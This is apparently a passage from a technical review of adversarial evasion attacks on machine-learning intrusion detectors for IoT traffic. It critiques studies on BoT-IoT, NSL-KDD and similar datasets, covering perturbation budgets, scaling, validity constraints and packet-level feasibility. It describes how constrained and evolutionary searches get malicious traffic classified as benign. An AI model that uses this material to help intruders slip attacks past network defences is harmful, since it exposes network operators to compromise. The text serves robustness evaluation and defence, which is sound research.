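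These numbers measure the detector's performance, and reflect the car's driving less directly. The changes were added digitally on the server just before detection, so they didn't have to work through a camera. An attacker with that much access to the server could probably alter the steering commands directly. Al Islam and El-Wakeel's driving trials tested network faults instead. With a delay of 150 milliseconds between car and server, the car failed to stop at any of three stop signs, even though the images were unaltered.

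## Applying image attacks directly to IoT traffic records

FGSM and PGD require only a list of numbers, a correct label and a gradient, and all three are available when a neural network classifies network traffic. Researchers could therefore run these image attacks unmodified on IoT traffic records, and accuracy fell about as sharply as it had on images. This drop is harder to interpret, because the same ε can be a trivial change in one column of a record and an enormous change in another, and because many of the resulting errors would not help an intruder.

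### From packets to a row of numbers

Koroniotis, Moustafa and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things*, describe how they built BoT-IoT, a dataset that many later studies use. They simulated a smart home with a weather station, a fridge, motion-activated lights, a garage door and a thermostat, while four machines attacked other computers on the network. A capture program saved 69.3 gigabytes of packets. A second program, Argus, wrote one record for each flow, which is a set of packets with the same source address, source port, destination address, destination port and protocol.

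Suppose the thermostat sends six packets to a server and receives four back over two seconds. The flow record lists ten packets, a duration of two seconds and a rate of five packets a second, but not what the packets contained. Koroniotis and colleagues knew which machines were attacking, so they used the addresses in each record to label it as normal or attack. They also added 14 columns computed over windows of 100 connections, such as the number of inbound connections per source address.

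A neural network needs numbers on comparable scales, so two conversions follow. Categories become integers: the connection states RST, CON and REQ, for example, became 1, 2 and 3. Min–max scaling then squeezes every column into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{M_i - m_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the raw value in column $i$, and $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the smallest and largest values in that column.

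The columns depend on the software that reads the packets. *Revisiting Network Traffic Analysis* (Vitorino, 2025) compares three IoT datasets, each built with a different tool, that have 47, 23 and 39 columns.

Attack software can treat a scaled row of traffic data as a very small image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a free library, developed largely at IBM, that packages the standard attacks. The paper mostly assumes images with a width, a height and colour channels, but the library needs only the model's gradients, the shape of its input, and the lowest and highest values allowed. A researcher can supply all of these for a table with ten columns, and the library's documentation now lists tables among the data it handles. The software clips each value to the allowed range, but it does not require a connection state to be one of the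 listed codes. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) points out that even after a researcher repairs the obvious inconsistencies, there may be no real sequence of packets that would produce the altered row.

### An early test on BoT-IoT

In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (2019), Ibitoye, Shafiq and Matrawy said they believed they were the first to attack a deep learning intrusion detector for an IoT network. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists 20 studies of attacks on IoT security models, and theirs is the earliest on intrusion detection. Seven of the 20 used FGSM or a repeated version of it.

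Ibitoye and colleagues used a reduced version of BoT-IoT with about 3.6 million records in five classes. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack overloads a machine until it can no longer serve its users, and a distributed one (DDoS) does so from many machines at once. Reconnaissance means scanning a network for weaknesses, and theft covers stolen files and recorded keystrokes. The test set was very uneven:

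| Class | Test records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 385,309 | 52.5% |
| DoS | 330,112 | 45.0% |
| Reconnaissance | 18,163 | 2.5% |
| Normal | 107 | 0.015% |
| Theft | 14 | 0.002% |

They trained two small networks, each with three hidden layers of 16 units. One was an ordinary feedforward network, and the other was a "self-normalizing" network, which uses a function called SELU to keep the average and spread of each layer's outputs steady. They then altered the records with the toolbox's versions of FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD, using full knowledge of the networks and counting any wrong classification as a success.

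The feedforward network classified 95.1% of the clean records correctly. Its accuracy fell to 24% under FGSM, 18% under the basic iterative method and 31% under PGD. The self-normalizing network was less accurate on clean records, but its accuracy fell less under attack. Without input scaling, both networks were less accurate on clean records but appeared to resist the attacks better. Ibitoye and colleagues conclude that scaling the inputs makes a detector more vulnerable.

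Later work from the same laboratory casts some doubt on the advantage of the self-normalizing network. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) ran about 2,200 experiments with the same toolbox and the same three attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of ordinary network traffic. They found the opposite ranking: networks built from ReLU, the function in Ibitoye's feedforward network, resisted the attacks better than networks built from ELU, of which SELU is a scaled version. Both results could be right, since the data and network sizes differ. However, elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, so their ranking may partly reflect how well the attacks worked rather than how robust the networks are.

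Ibitoye and colleagues say they used the ten best features that the makers of BoT-IoT had selected, but their table lists eleven, including a row identifier and each record's start time, neither of which is among the ten. Koroniotis and colleagues ran different attacks at different scheduled times, so a neural network that received either column could have learned to recognize attacks by when they ran instead of by their traffic. An intruder also cannot change the row number that a researcher's database assigns to a connection.

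### A missing budget and a weak PGD

Ibitoye and colleagues do not state ε. Without it, nobody can tell whether 24% accuracy reflects a fragile network or a very large change to the records. They may have kept the toolbox's default, but this is a guess. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) gives the default as 0.3, with a step size of 0.1, though the earlier release they used may have had a different one. On columns scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 would let the attack move every value by up to 30% of its full range.

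The order of the three results is also odd. PGD should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM, but here it left the network with 31% accuracy, compared with 24% for FGSM. The gap of 13 percentage points between PGD and the basic iterative method is stranger still, since the two differ mainly in PGD's random start. The test set had more than 700,000 records, so the gap cannot be explained by which records happened to be chosen.

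The network probably isn't the cause either, since the basic iterative method worked better on it than FGSM did. A poorly configured PGD is more likely. For instance, if ε is 0.3 and the attack takes ten steps of 0.01, no value can move more than 0.1 from its starting point, whereas FGSM can move it by the full 0.3 in one step. The paper's description of PGD also makes a configuration mistake more plausible, because it attributes the random start to FGSM instead of PGD. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, the iterative attacks generally succeeded more often than FGSM, as expected.

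A few more numbers in the paper would have settled this. *AMDS* (2026), which uses the same toolbox on traffic records, reports ε = 0.02 with 20 steps of 0.005 for its main PGD attack. The steps add up to five times the budget, so a reader can see that the attack had enough steps to reach the limit from any starting point.

### A wrong class can still raise an alarm

Ibitoye and colleagues counted every wrong class as an error. That is reasonable for an image classifier, but a detector that labels a DDoS attack as a DoS attack still raises an alarm. The intruder benefits only if the detector classifies the attack as normal traffic.

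DoS and DDoS records made up 97.5% of the test set. If an adversarial attack had only swapped those two labels on every such record, accuracy would have dropped below 3% even though the network still detected every intrusion. At 18% accuracy, the network misclassified about 600,000 records, and all of these errors could have been swaps between DoS and DDoS. The published accuracy is therefore consistent with no attack records passing as normal, but also with about 82% of them doing so.

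A classifier is quite likely to confuse DoS and DDoS records in this dataset. Koroniotis and colleagues generated both kinds of flood with the same tools, one for TCP and UDP traffic and another for web requests, so the records probably look alike. An untargeted attack raises the loss in whatever direction is easiest, which for a DDoS record may well be towards DoS.

Misclassifying all 107 normal records would lower accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points, so accuracy reveals little about how a model handles normal traffic. In Koroniotis and colleagues' own results, one classifier labelled 413 of 477 normal records as attacks and still scored 99.99%. Such a detector would be unusable on a working network, where most traffic is normal, because it would raise too many false alarms.

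Ibitoye and colleagues set out to make the classifier unreliable, and they argue that the type of attack matters to an investigator examining the records afterwards. If the classifier labels a DDoS attack as DoS, the investigator could look for one machine instead of many. But their result does not measure how often an intruder would escape detection. To measure this, a researcher would alter only the attack records, aim each one at the normal class, and report the share of previously detected attacks that the model now classifies as normal.

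Newer work still has this problem. elShehaby and Matrawy describe an attacker who wants malicious traffic to pass as benign, but they count an attack as successful whenever the model switches from the correct class to any wrong one. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) comes closer to measuring an intruder's goal because it reports detection rates for each type of attack. Its black-box attacker, which uses surrogate models, reduced the share of DDoS attacks that one detector caught on the BoT-IoT dataset from 100% to 14%. On ToN-IoT, another IoT dataset, the share caught by the same type of detector fell from 96% to 38%.

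### What ε means after scaling

All the pixels in an image share one scale, so an ℓ∞ budget allows the same change in brightness everywhere. The columns of a flow record have different units and very different ranges. After min–max scaling, a budget of ε allows a raw change of

$$|\Delta x_i| \le \varepsilon\,(M_i - m_i).$$

Suppose the packet rate in a dataset runs from 0 to 1,000,000 packets a second. With ε = 0.01, an attack can change the rate by up to 10,000 packets a second. The thermostat's flow could go from five packets a second to 10,005, a change of only 0.01 in the scaled column. If connection times in the same dataset run from 0 to 5 seconds, the same ε allows a change of up to 0.05 seconds.

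The largest value in a column sets its scale, and in a dataset full of floods that value can be very large. If every normal device in this example sends fewer than 1,000 packets a second, all normal traffic lies between 0 and 0.001 on the scaled column. A budget of 0.01 is then ten times as wide as the whole normal range. An adversarial attack could use it to change a flood of 8,000 packets a second to zero in the data, but an intruder who cut the real traffic that much would end the flood.

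Many studies instead scale by the standard deviation, which measures how widely a column's values are spread. They subtract the column's average and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so the budget allows a raw change of $\varepsilon\sigma_i$. If the packet rate has a standard deviation of 20,000, then ε = 0.01 allows a change of 200 packets a second instead of 10,000, so two papers can report the same ε but allow changes that differ by a factor of 50.

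The choice of distance also affects how much an attack can change a record. *AMDS* ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 on records with 77 columns, and only 16.6% of its attacks on one dataset succeeded, which the paper attributes to the small budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 would allow all 77 columns to change by 0.02 at once, for an ℓ2 distance of about 0.18, almost nine times the budget *AMDS* used.

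Scale may also explain why Ibitoye and colleagues found unscaled inputs "more robust", although they do not consider this. If they used the same ε in both experiments, the attack on unscaled data was far weaker in the columns with large ranges. With an ε of 0.3, an attack could add 300,000 packets a second to the packet rate if that column was scaled, but only 0.3 of a packet a second if it was not.

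A linear detector makes the effect easy to see. If its score is $\sum_i w_i z_i + b$, where the $z_i$ are the scaled inputs, FGSM changes the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Now build the scaling into the detector, so that it accepts raw records and divides each column by its range $R_i = M_i - m_i$ internally. It gives exactly the same answer for every record as before. But an attack that applies ε to the raw inputs now changes the score by only

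$$\varepsilon \sum_i \frac{|w_i|}{R_i}.$$

The effect is a million times smaller for the packet rate. The detector looks far more robust, although its behaviour on real traffic has not changed.

This does not prove that the finding is an artefact. Ibitoye and colleagues trained new networks on the unscaled data, so they were comparing different detectors, and columns with short ranges, such as times in seconds, would have kept much of their exposure to the attack. The lower clean accuracy suggests another explanation, since a badly trained network may give nearly the same answer to every input. A network that always answered "DDoS" would score 52.5% on this test set both before and after an attack, so its accuracy would not change even though it was useless as a detector. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give each raw column its own budget, $\varepsilon R_i$, so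 that both networks faced the same changes in packets and seconds.

### A 2026 comparison by model and attack category

Researchers still use the same approach. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, applies the original FGSM formula to records from an IoT dataset. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is more detailed and breaks the results down by type of attack. It uses ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.23 million flow records with 12 classes: benign traffic and 11 kinds of attack.

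Raj and colleagues compared three models on 30 features. The first consists of six fully connected layers, although they call it a convolutional network (CNN), a design that looks for local patterns. The second is an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, although they gave it each record as a sequence of length one. The third is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. A random forest has no gradient, so they tested it on adversarial examples made for the CNN.

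They report running FGSM and PGD with budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using 40 PGD steps of a quarter of the budget each. They describe a budget of ε = 0.01 as 1% of the feature range, but they scaled the features by the standard deviation, so it is one hundredth of a standard deviation. The table gives accuracy on 246,283 test records.

| Attack | ε | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
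| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

For both neural networks, PGD did more damage than FGSM at every budget, and larger budgets did more damage than smaller ones, as expected of working attacks. The forest had the best clean accuracy, but its accuracy collapsed at the smallest budget, even though the attack was not designed for it. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the hard thresholds in its trees, where a tiny change to one column can send a record down a different branch.

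The forest's accuracy is suspiciously close to 26.9%, the share of benign records in the test set. A model that called everything benign would have that accuracy and an average F1, weighted by class size, of 0.114. (F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.) In five of the six attacks, the forest's accuracy was between 26.6% and 26.9%, and its F1 was between 0.112 and 0.118. If it was calling nearly everything benign, malicious traffic was passing as benign rather than being mistaken for another type of malicious traffic. But Raj and colleagues also say that the forest's benign classification "essentially failed completely". That is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because calling everything benign would give that class an F1 of about 0.42. A count of which classes the forest mistook for which would resolve this.

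The two neural networks did worst on benign traffic, where F1 fell from nearly 1 to about 0.2 under FGSM at ε = 0.1. F1 fell moderately for reconnaissance and denial-of-service attacks, and hardly at all for password guessing. F1 for benign traffic falls both when the model calls attacks benign and when it calls benign traffic an attack. Raj and colleagues altered the benign records along with the rest, so some of the loss probably consists of false alarms. An intruder might want to flood analysts with false alarms, but that is a different aim from evading detection. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), which uses the same attacks on traffic inside vehicles, names the two errors separately in its title.

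The evidence for other claims about categories is weaker. The spoofing category has only one test record. Raj and colleagues also call reconnaissance attacks vulnerable in every model, citing low scores on CLEVER, which is meant to estimate the smallest change that would alter a model's answer. But they calculate it as the average distance between 100 records of the same class. This calculation doesn't involve a model, so it would give the same score for all three models, however robust they were.

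Raj and colleagues recommend CNN-based detectors for hostile networks, but the model they call a CNN contains no convolution. Their results favour it only at the smallest perturbation budget. At the two larger budgets, the LSTM was slightly more accurate under both FGSM and PGD. The researchers also concede that all the changes made by these attacks would produce broken packets.

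## Keeping altered traffic valid and harmful

An attack on traffic records can fail by producing broken packets, or by producing traffic that crosses the network normally but no longer does any damage. An intruder has to avoid both outcomes, and researchers disagree about how much this protects a detector.

### Valid traffic that does no harm

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, explain validity with two columns of a flow record, the shortest and longest gaps between packets. Suppose that in a flood aimed at a server, the shortest gap is 0.1 milliseconds and the longest is 20. An attack that raises only the shortest gap, to 50 milliseconds, might make a model classify the flow as benign. But the altered record is invalid, because no flow can have a shortest gap that exceeds its longest.

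The attack could instead raise the gaps to 500 and 800 milliseconds. The resulting record is valid, but it describes a machine that sends at most two packets a second, which will not overload a server. Vitorino and colleagues say that such a record lacks coherence, because it no longer fits the class it came from. A model that labels it benign is right, so the record is not an adversarial example.

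To enforce coherence, they require that the shortest gap between packets never exceed the highest value recorded for that type of attack. This is easy to check, but it doesn't measure harm directly. A flood slightly slower than any in the dataset might still disable a cheap camera, while a faster one might not disrupt a large server. A flood's effect depends on its target, and a flow record contains little information about the target.

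### Categories and protocol rules

Many datasets give each category its own column, which is called one-hot encoding. With columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP, a TCP flow is (1, 0, 0). An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 might turn this into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which matches no protocol. Rounding restores the original values. To switch the flow to UDP, the attack would have to produce (0, 1, 0), which changes two columns by 1, ten times what ε allows.

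Even a clean switch can break other rules, because the protocol limits what the rest of the record can contain. A UDP flow has no TCP flags, for example, and some services run only over TCP. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, call the protocol a primary feature and write its rules in the form

$$x_{\text{TCP}} \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n),$$

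where $Y_i$ is the set of values that column $i$ may take in a TCP flow. They learned the rules from data, allowing a feature to appear with a protocol if at least one training record combined the two. In NSL-KDD, a much-used dataset of general network traffic, this allowed 112 features with TCP, 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP.

Learned rules can be too strict, since they forbid legitimate combinations that are missing from the training data. They can also be too loose, because each condition in the formula restricts one column at a time. The formula therefore cannot express rules that compare two columns, such as the one about the shortest and longest gaps.

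### Discarding broken records

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid results. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, did this with seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, altering only the malicious records. Depending on the attack, up to 80.3% of the results were invalid. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the fewest invalid records, which Grini and colleagues attributed to its very small changes. They considered FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method poorly suited to network traffic because these attacks change every column.

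Their filter requires each binary column to hold 0 or 1, each record to have exactly one protocol, and the service and connection flag to suit that protocol. It does not compare continuous columns with one another, so it would accept a record whose shortest gap was longer than its longest gap. A stricter filter would have rejected more records.

But the filter may also have rejected records that needed only rounding. Grini and colleagues say they round binary columns to the nearest whole number, while their printed algorithm casts them to integers, which in most programming languages drops the fraction. If their code does the same, a TCP column lowered from 1 to 0.9 becomes 0, and the filter discards a record that would have passed with rounding.

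### Changing only a few columns

An attack that changes few columns has fewer chances to break a rule. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore adapted JSMA, the image attack that changes as few pixels as possible. Their version can raise the values in some columns and lower them in others in the same attack, and it checks the protocol rules after every choice. In their example, it changes the service of a UDP record from TFTP to FTP, another file-transfer service. FTP runs over TCP, so the algorithm switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every column that TCP does not allow. From then on, the attack can choose only columns that TCP allows.

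In one run on NSL-KDD, the attack got nearly all of 3,884 malicious records classified as benign by changing about four features in each. The reported success rate across the experiments was 100% on most of the inputs attempted. However, the detector was already weak. It had labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious records in this run's test data, or 39%, as benign before any were altered.

Vitorino and colleagues object that when JSMA changes a few columns, the new values are often incompatible with the rest of the record. For example, the protocol rules would not prevent it from raising the shortest gap and leaving the longest unchanged.

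It is also unclear whether the altered records would still do harm. A record that has switched from UDP to TCP describes a different connection. In Sheatsley and colleagues' experiment, the most common changes were setting the service to IRC, a chat system, and raising a count of file accesses, because records with those values were mostly benign in the dataset. They did not test whether the altered attacks would work. They explain that this depends on the target network, and that the network behind an old dataset is hard to recreate.

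Sheatsley and colleagues tested what happens when an intruder has to leave some features alone to keep an attack working. They froze random sets of NSL-KDD's 41 features and made about 17.7 million adversarial examples by changing the rest. The success rate began to drop once the attack could change only about 12 features, and with five it was slightly under 50%. They conclude that attackers still have plenty of room to evade detection.

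Freezing features at random probably makes evasion look easier than it is, because the features that make an attack harmful are often the ones that reveal it. A flood, for example, needs a high packet rate to work, and that rate also helps reveal it. Random selection will often leave the packet rate free to change, even though lowering it would stop the flood from working.

### Building the rules into the search

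Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) uses the rules during the search. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes CPGD and develops two stronger successors. The paper allows four kinds of rule: some columns cannot change, each column has a minimum and maximum, each column has a type (such as whole number or category), and some columns must stand in a fixed relation to others.

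CPGD turns each rule $j$ into a penalty $p_j(x)$, which is zero when the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it. The attacker then raises

$$L'(x) = L(f(x),y) - \sum_j p_j(x)$$

instead of the loss alone. For the two gaps, a suitable penalty is

$$p(x) = \max(0,\; x_{\text{short}} - x_{\text{long}}).$$

Each step follows the gradient of $L'$, and two corrections come after it:

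$$x_{k+1} = R\Big(\Pi\big(x_k + \eta_k \nabla L'(x_k)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the record to the budget, as in ordinary PGD. The repair step $R$ deals with rules that fix one column exactly in terms of others. If the average packet size must equal the total bytes divided by the number of packets, the repair step recalculates the average and overwrites whatever the gradient put there. (Simonetto and colleagues introduce the repair step as new in their own attack, although their formula for CPGD includes it too.)

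A penalty discourages an attack from breaking a rule but does not prevent it. Suppose a record's shortest gap between packets already exceeds its longest, and the loss rises by 4 for every unit added to the shortest gap. To increase the loss, the attack pushes the shortest gap up at a rate of 4, while the penalty pushes it down and the longest gap up, each at a rate of 1. The shortest gap therefore rises by 3 for every 1 that the longest rises, and the violation grows with each step. The search can end with a record that fools the model but could not exist.

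Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD also searched badly, so they developed constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD). It begins with a step size of twice the budget and halves the step size whenever progress stalls. It repairs the record after every step, carries part of each step into the next, and runs from both the original record and a random point within the budget.

CPGD's step size seems to have been a serious weakness. It shrinks on a fixed schedule, and with the settings in this comparison the ten step sizes were 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on, which add up to about 0.11ε. If the attack scales each gradient to length one, as ℓ2 attacks usually do, the search can use only about 11% of its budget of ε.

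CAPGD still relies on gradients, so Simonetto and colleagues combined it with MOEVA, an evolutionary search that needs none. MOEVA combines and mutates a population of altered records and keeps the best for the next round, but it is slow. The combined attack, called the constrained adaptive attack (CAA), tries CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records that CAPGD could not get past the model.

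They tested the attacks on neural networks designed for tabular data, limiting each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. They altered only harmful examples that the model had caught, and counted any invalid record an attack produced as still caught. The phishing data describe web addresses by 63 features and come with 14 rules, including one that a host name cannot be longer than the full address. The botnet data describe traffic from computers under an intruder's control, with 756 features and 360 rules. The table gives the percentage of harmful examples that each model still caught.

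| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

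The phishing TabTransformer kept 91.9% accuracy under CPGD but only 10.9% under CAPGD with the same budget and rules, so testing with CPGD alone would have made it look robust. Removing CAPGD's adaptive step size weakened the attack most, raising accuracy to 34.6%. Removing the repair step made no difference on this model, probably because the phishing rules are mostly inequalities and if–then conditions, which the repair step does not handle. On credit data with more complicated rules, removing it raised one model's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%.

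On the botnet data, CAPGD got no records past any of the five models. The evolutionary search got every record past TabNet and more than half past VIME, so valid evasions existed where the gradient attacks found none. RLN caught 94.0% after 100 rounds of the search, but none after 1,000. Only TabTransformer and STG held up against the longer search. They may be robust, or a better search might evade them.

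### How to count the invalid examples

Suppose a detector catches all of 100 malicious records, and an ordinary PGD attack then gets 90 of them past it. Of those 90 altered records, 72 are invalid and 18 are valid. An attack that obeys the rules then tries again on the 82 records for which PGD found no valid evasion, and succeeds with 42. These invented counts give three very different scores for the same detector:

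| Treatment of the 72 invalid records | Records the detector still catches | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successful attacks | 10 | 10% |
| Count them as failed attacks | 10 + 72 = 82 | 82% |
| Search again within the rules | 82 − 42 = 40 | 40% |

The 10% figure includes attacks that nobody could carry out. The 82% figure applies only if an intruder gives up when the first attempt breaks a rule. The 40% figure is the most informative, though a stronger search might lower it further.

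Grini and colleagues and Sheatsley and colleagues reached opposite conclusions from the same dataset, largely because they applied the constraints at different stages. Grini and colleagues filtered out invalid records after the attack, found that the "severity" of most attacks fell by between 52% and 99.8%, and concluded that constraints greatly reduce a model's vulnerability. Sheatsley and colleagues used a search that respected the rules, found that it nearly always succeeded, and concluded that constraints do not make a model robust. Filtering measures how often an attack designed for images happens to produce a valid record. An intruder who knows the rules would search within them from the start, so the success rate of such a search is a better measure of how well the rules protect a detector.

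Grini and colleagues' own results also show that filtering does not stop every attack. When they tested the altered records on other models, filtering reduced the severity of PGD from 53.8% to 1.7% for a support vector machine. But for a random forest, it reduced the severity of Carlini and Wagner's attack only from 39.2% to 31.4%. For a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a record by the most similar training records, the severity of JSMA rose from 35.4% to 44.1% after filtering.

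That rise is odd, because discarding records cannot increase the number that fool a model. Perhaps Grini and colleagues calculated the second percentage only over the records that survived the filter, or perhaps the filter's rounding happened to help the attack. In the invented example, leaving the 72 invalid records out of the total would give a fourth score of 36%, or 10 caught out of 28.

Sheatsley and colleagues have the better argument about what constraints can do, but their rules were fairly weak. Simonetto and colleagues' botnet results are more persuasive because their 360 rules include relations between columns and a ban on reducing the number of connections. Those rules stopped every gradient attack, but the longer evolutionary search completely defeated three of the five models. The constraints made evasions much harder to find but did not eliminate them for those three models.

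### From rows to packets

Even if an altered record passes every rule, the attacker still needs real traffic that produces it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the step from a real object to its features as a function $\varphi$. For a real object $z$, such as a program or a set of packets, the model receives $x = \varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack finds a useful change $\delta$ to $x$. Finding an object $z'$ for which $\varphi(z') = x + \delta$ is the inverse feature-mapping problem.

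This problem hardly arises for images. With traffic, many sets of packets can produce the same row of features, and some rows match no possible set of packets. The software that computes the features also usually provides no gradient, so an attacker cannot backpropagate the loss to the packets.

For example, a gradient-based attack on a flow of ten 100-byte packets sent over one second might raise the average packet size to 150 bytes and leave every other feature unchanged. No real flow could have these features, because ten packets averaging 150 bytes contain 1,500 bytes, not 1,000. The attacker could pad every packet with 50 bytes, but this also raises the total bytes, the largest packet size and the number of bytes per second. Adding one 650-byte packet would also give an average of 150 bytes, but the flow would then have 11 packets, 1,650 bytes in total and one packet far larger than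 the rest.

Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as $\eta$. After the attacker applies a sequence of edits $T$ to the real object, the model receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

The side effects follow from what the object needs to work, so they can push the model's output in either direction. If $\delta$ moves a record barely past the decision boundary, the side effects may push it back. An attacker therefore has reason to aim for a confident error in feature space, so that some margin remains after the side effects.

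Pierazzi and colleagues ask designers of such attacks to state which edits are available, what the altered object must still do, whether it would look plausible to a human inspector, and which automatic clean-up it must survive. For a flood, the available edits might be padding and delay. The traffic must still overload the target and look normal to an analyst, and routers must not discard its packets. No general procedure can prove that two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues use tests to check that an altered program still behaves as intended.

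"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. For network traffic, the first changes packets and the second changes the features computed from them. A defender who could show that no allowed change to the features fools the model would therefore not need to examine packets. A successful feature-space attack does not guarantee a problem-space attack, because there may be no valid packets that produce the changed features. It would if the attacker could set every feature independently to any allowed value, as with pixels.

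White-box attacks can sometimes produce real, working objects. Pierazzi and colleagues, with full knowledge of a detector for malicious Android apps, copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They only added code, so the malicious part stayed intact. The altered apps evaded both the original detector and a hardened version, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. An intruder can likewise add packets and bytes to traffic, but a connection depends on another machine's replies in a way that an app does not.

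### The case that evasion remains impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that outsiders lack almost everything a gradient attack requires. They cannot reach the row of features inside the detector. They are unlikely to know its parameters, or even which features it uses and how it scales them. They also cannot learn by trial and error, because the detector sends its alerts to the network's administrators and tells the sender of the traffic nothing.

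Some studies assume an intruder who has gained enough control of the detector to read its outputs. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such an intruder could try different changes to the traffic until one worked, without calculating gradients, and that the intruder's access would be a more serious problem for the organisation than adversarial examples.

Their other objections concern the traffic itself. Many columns describe the server's replies, such as the number of bytes it sends back, which the intruder does not control. Changing a packet's contents can destroy the malicious command inside it, and a faulty header makes the receiving machine discard the packet. They also cite researchers who worked with industry and could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients.

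From this they conclude that a practical attack must work without knowledge of the model, alter packets instead of rows, and preserve both the connection and the traffic's harmful effect. None of the white-box attacks on IoT records in the previous section meets this standard. This is a convincing objection to citing those results as evidence that outsiders can evade detectors in the field, but a weaker objection to worst-case testing by the detector's owner.

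### Attacking with yesterday's gradients

elShehaby and Matrawy also point out that most studies attack a model that never changes, while a working detector needs regular retraining as traffic changes. To test the effect, they trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whose records are divided by day. They retrained each model daily on a random sample of all the data so far. They then took the gradients from one day and used them for FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method on that day's model and on the models of the next two days.

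On the first day, the attacks considerably lowered the performance of all three models, especially the support vector machine. The models were then retrained on data that contained no adversarial examples. The same gradients had little effect on the next day's models, which were all back above 90% in both accuracy and F1 and stayed stable the day after. The attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the first day's model and could edit its input directly, so elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to hinder a realistic attacker even more.

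Such a quick recovery is surprising because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Sheatsley and colleagues trained five neural networks on separate fifths of their data, and examples made for one network fooled the others 73% of the time on average. A model retrained on a sample that includes the old data should resemble its predecessor at least as closely as those five networks resembled one another.

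The result for the support vector machine is especially hard to explain by stale gradients alone. For a linear model, FGSM uses only the signs of the weights. The three-input classifier from the section on image attacks had weights of (2, −1, 0.5). If retraining changed them to (1.6, −1.3, 0.7), every sign would stay the same, and yesterday's attack would still be the worst possible one today. In general, old FGSM changes move the score of a retrained linear model by

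$$\varepsilon \sum_i w'_i \operatorname{sign}(w_i),$$

where $w$ holds the old weights and $w'$ the new ones. For the attack to lose most of its effect, either many important weights must change sign, or the retrained model must place most records much further from its boundary.

Either could happen if the data changed a lot overnight. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was recorded in planned scenarios, so its days may differ more than consecutive days on a real network. Attacking the retrained models with new gradients would help to explain the recovery. If accuracy fell again, the old gradients had gone out of date; otherwise, the later models were harder to attack.

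### Attacks that alter the packets

The best evidence against elShehaby and Matrawy's argument comes from attacks that change traffic directly and need no gradients from the target. They review three such attacks themselves. In a 2024 attack, infected machines inside an organisation add small random amounts of padding to their packets without knowing anything about the detector. In a 2025 attack, the attacker watches indirect signs of the detector's workload, such as response times, and gradually adjusts the traffic. In a 2023 attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model on captured traffic, then changes the timing, number and size of a botnet's packets.

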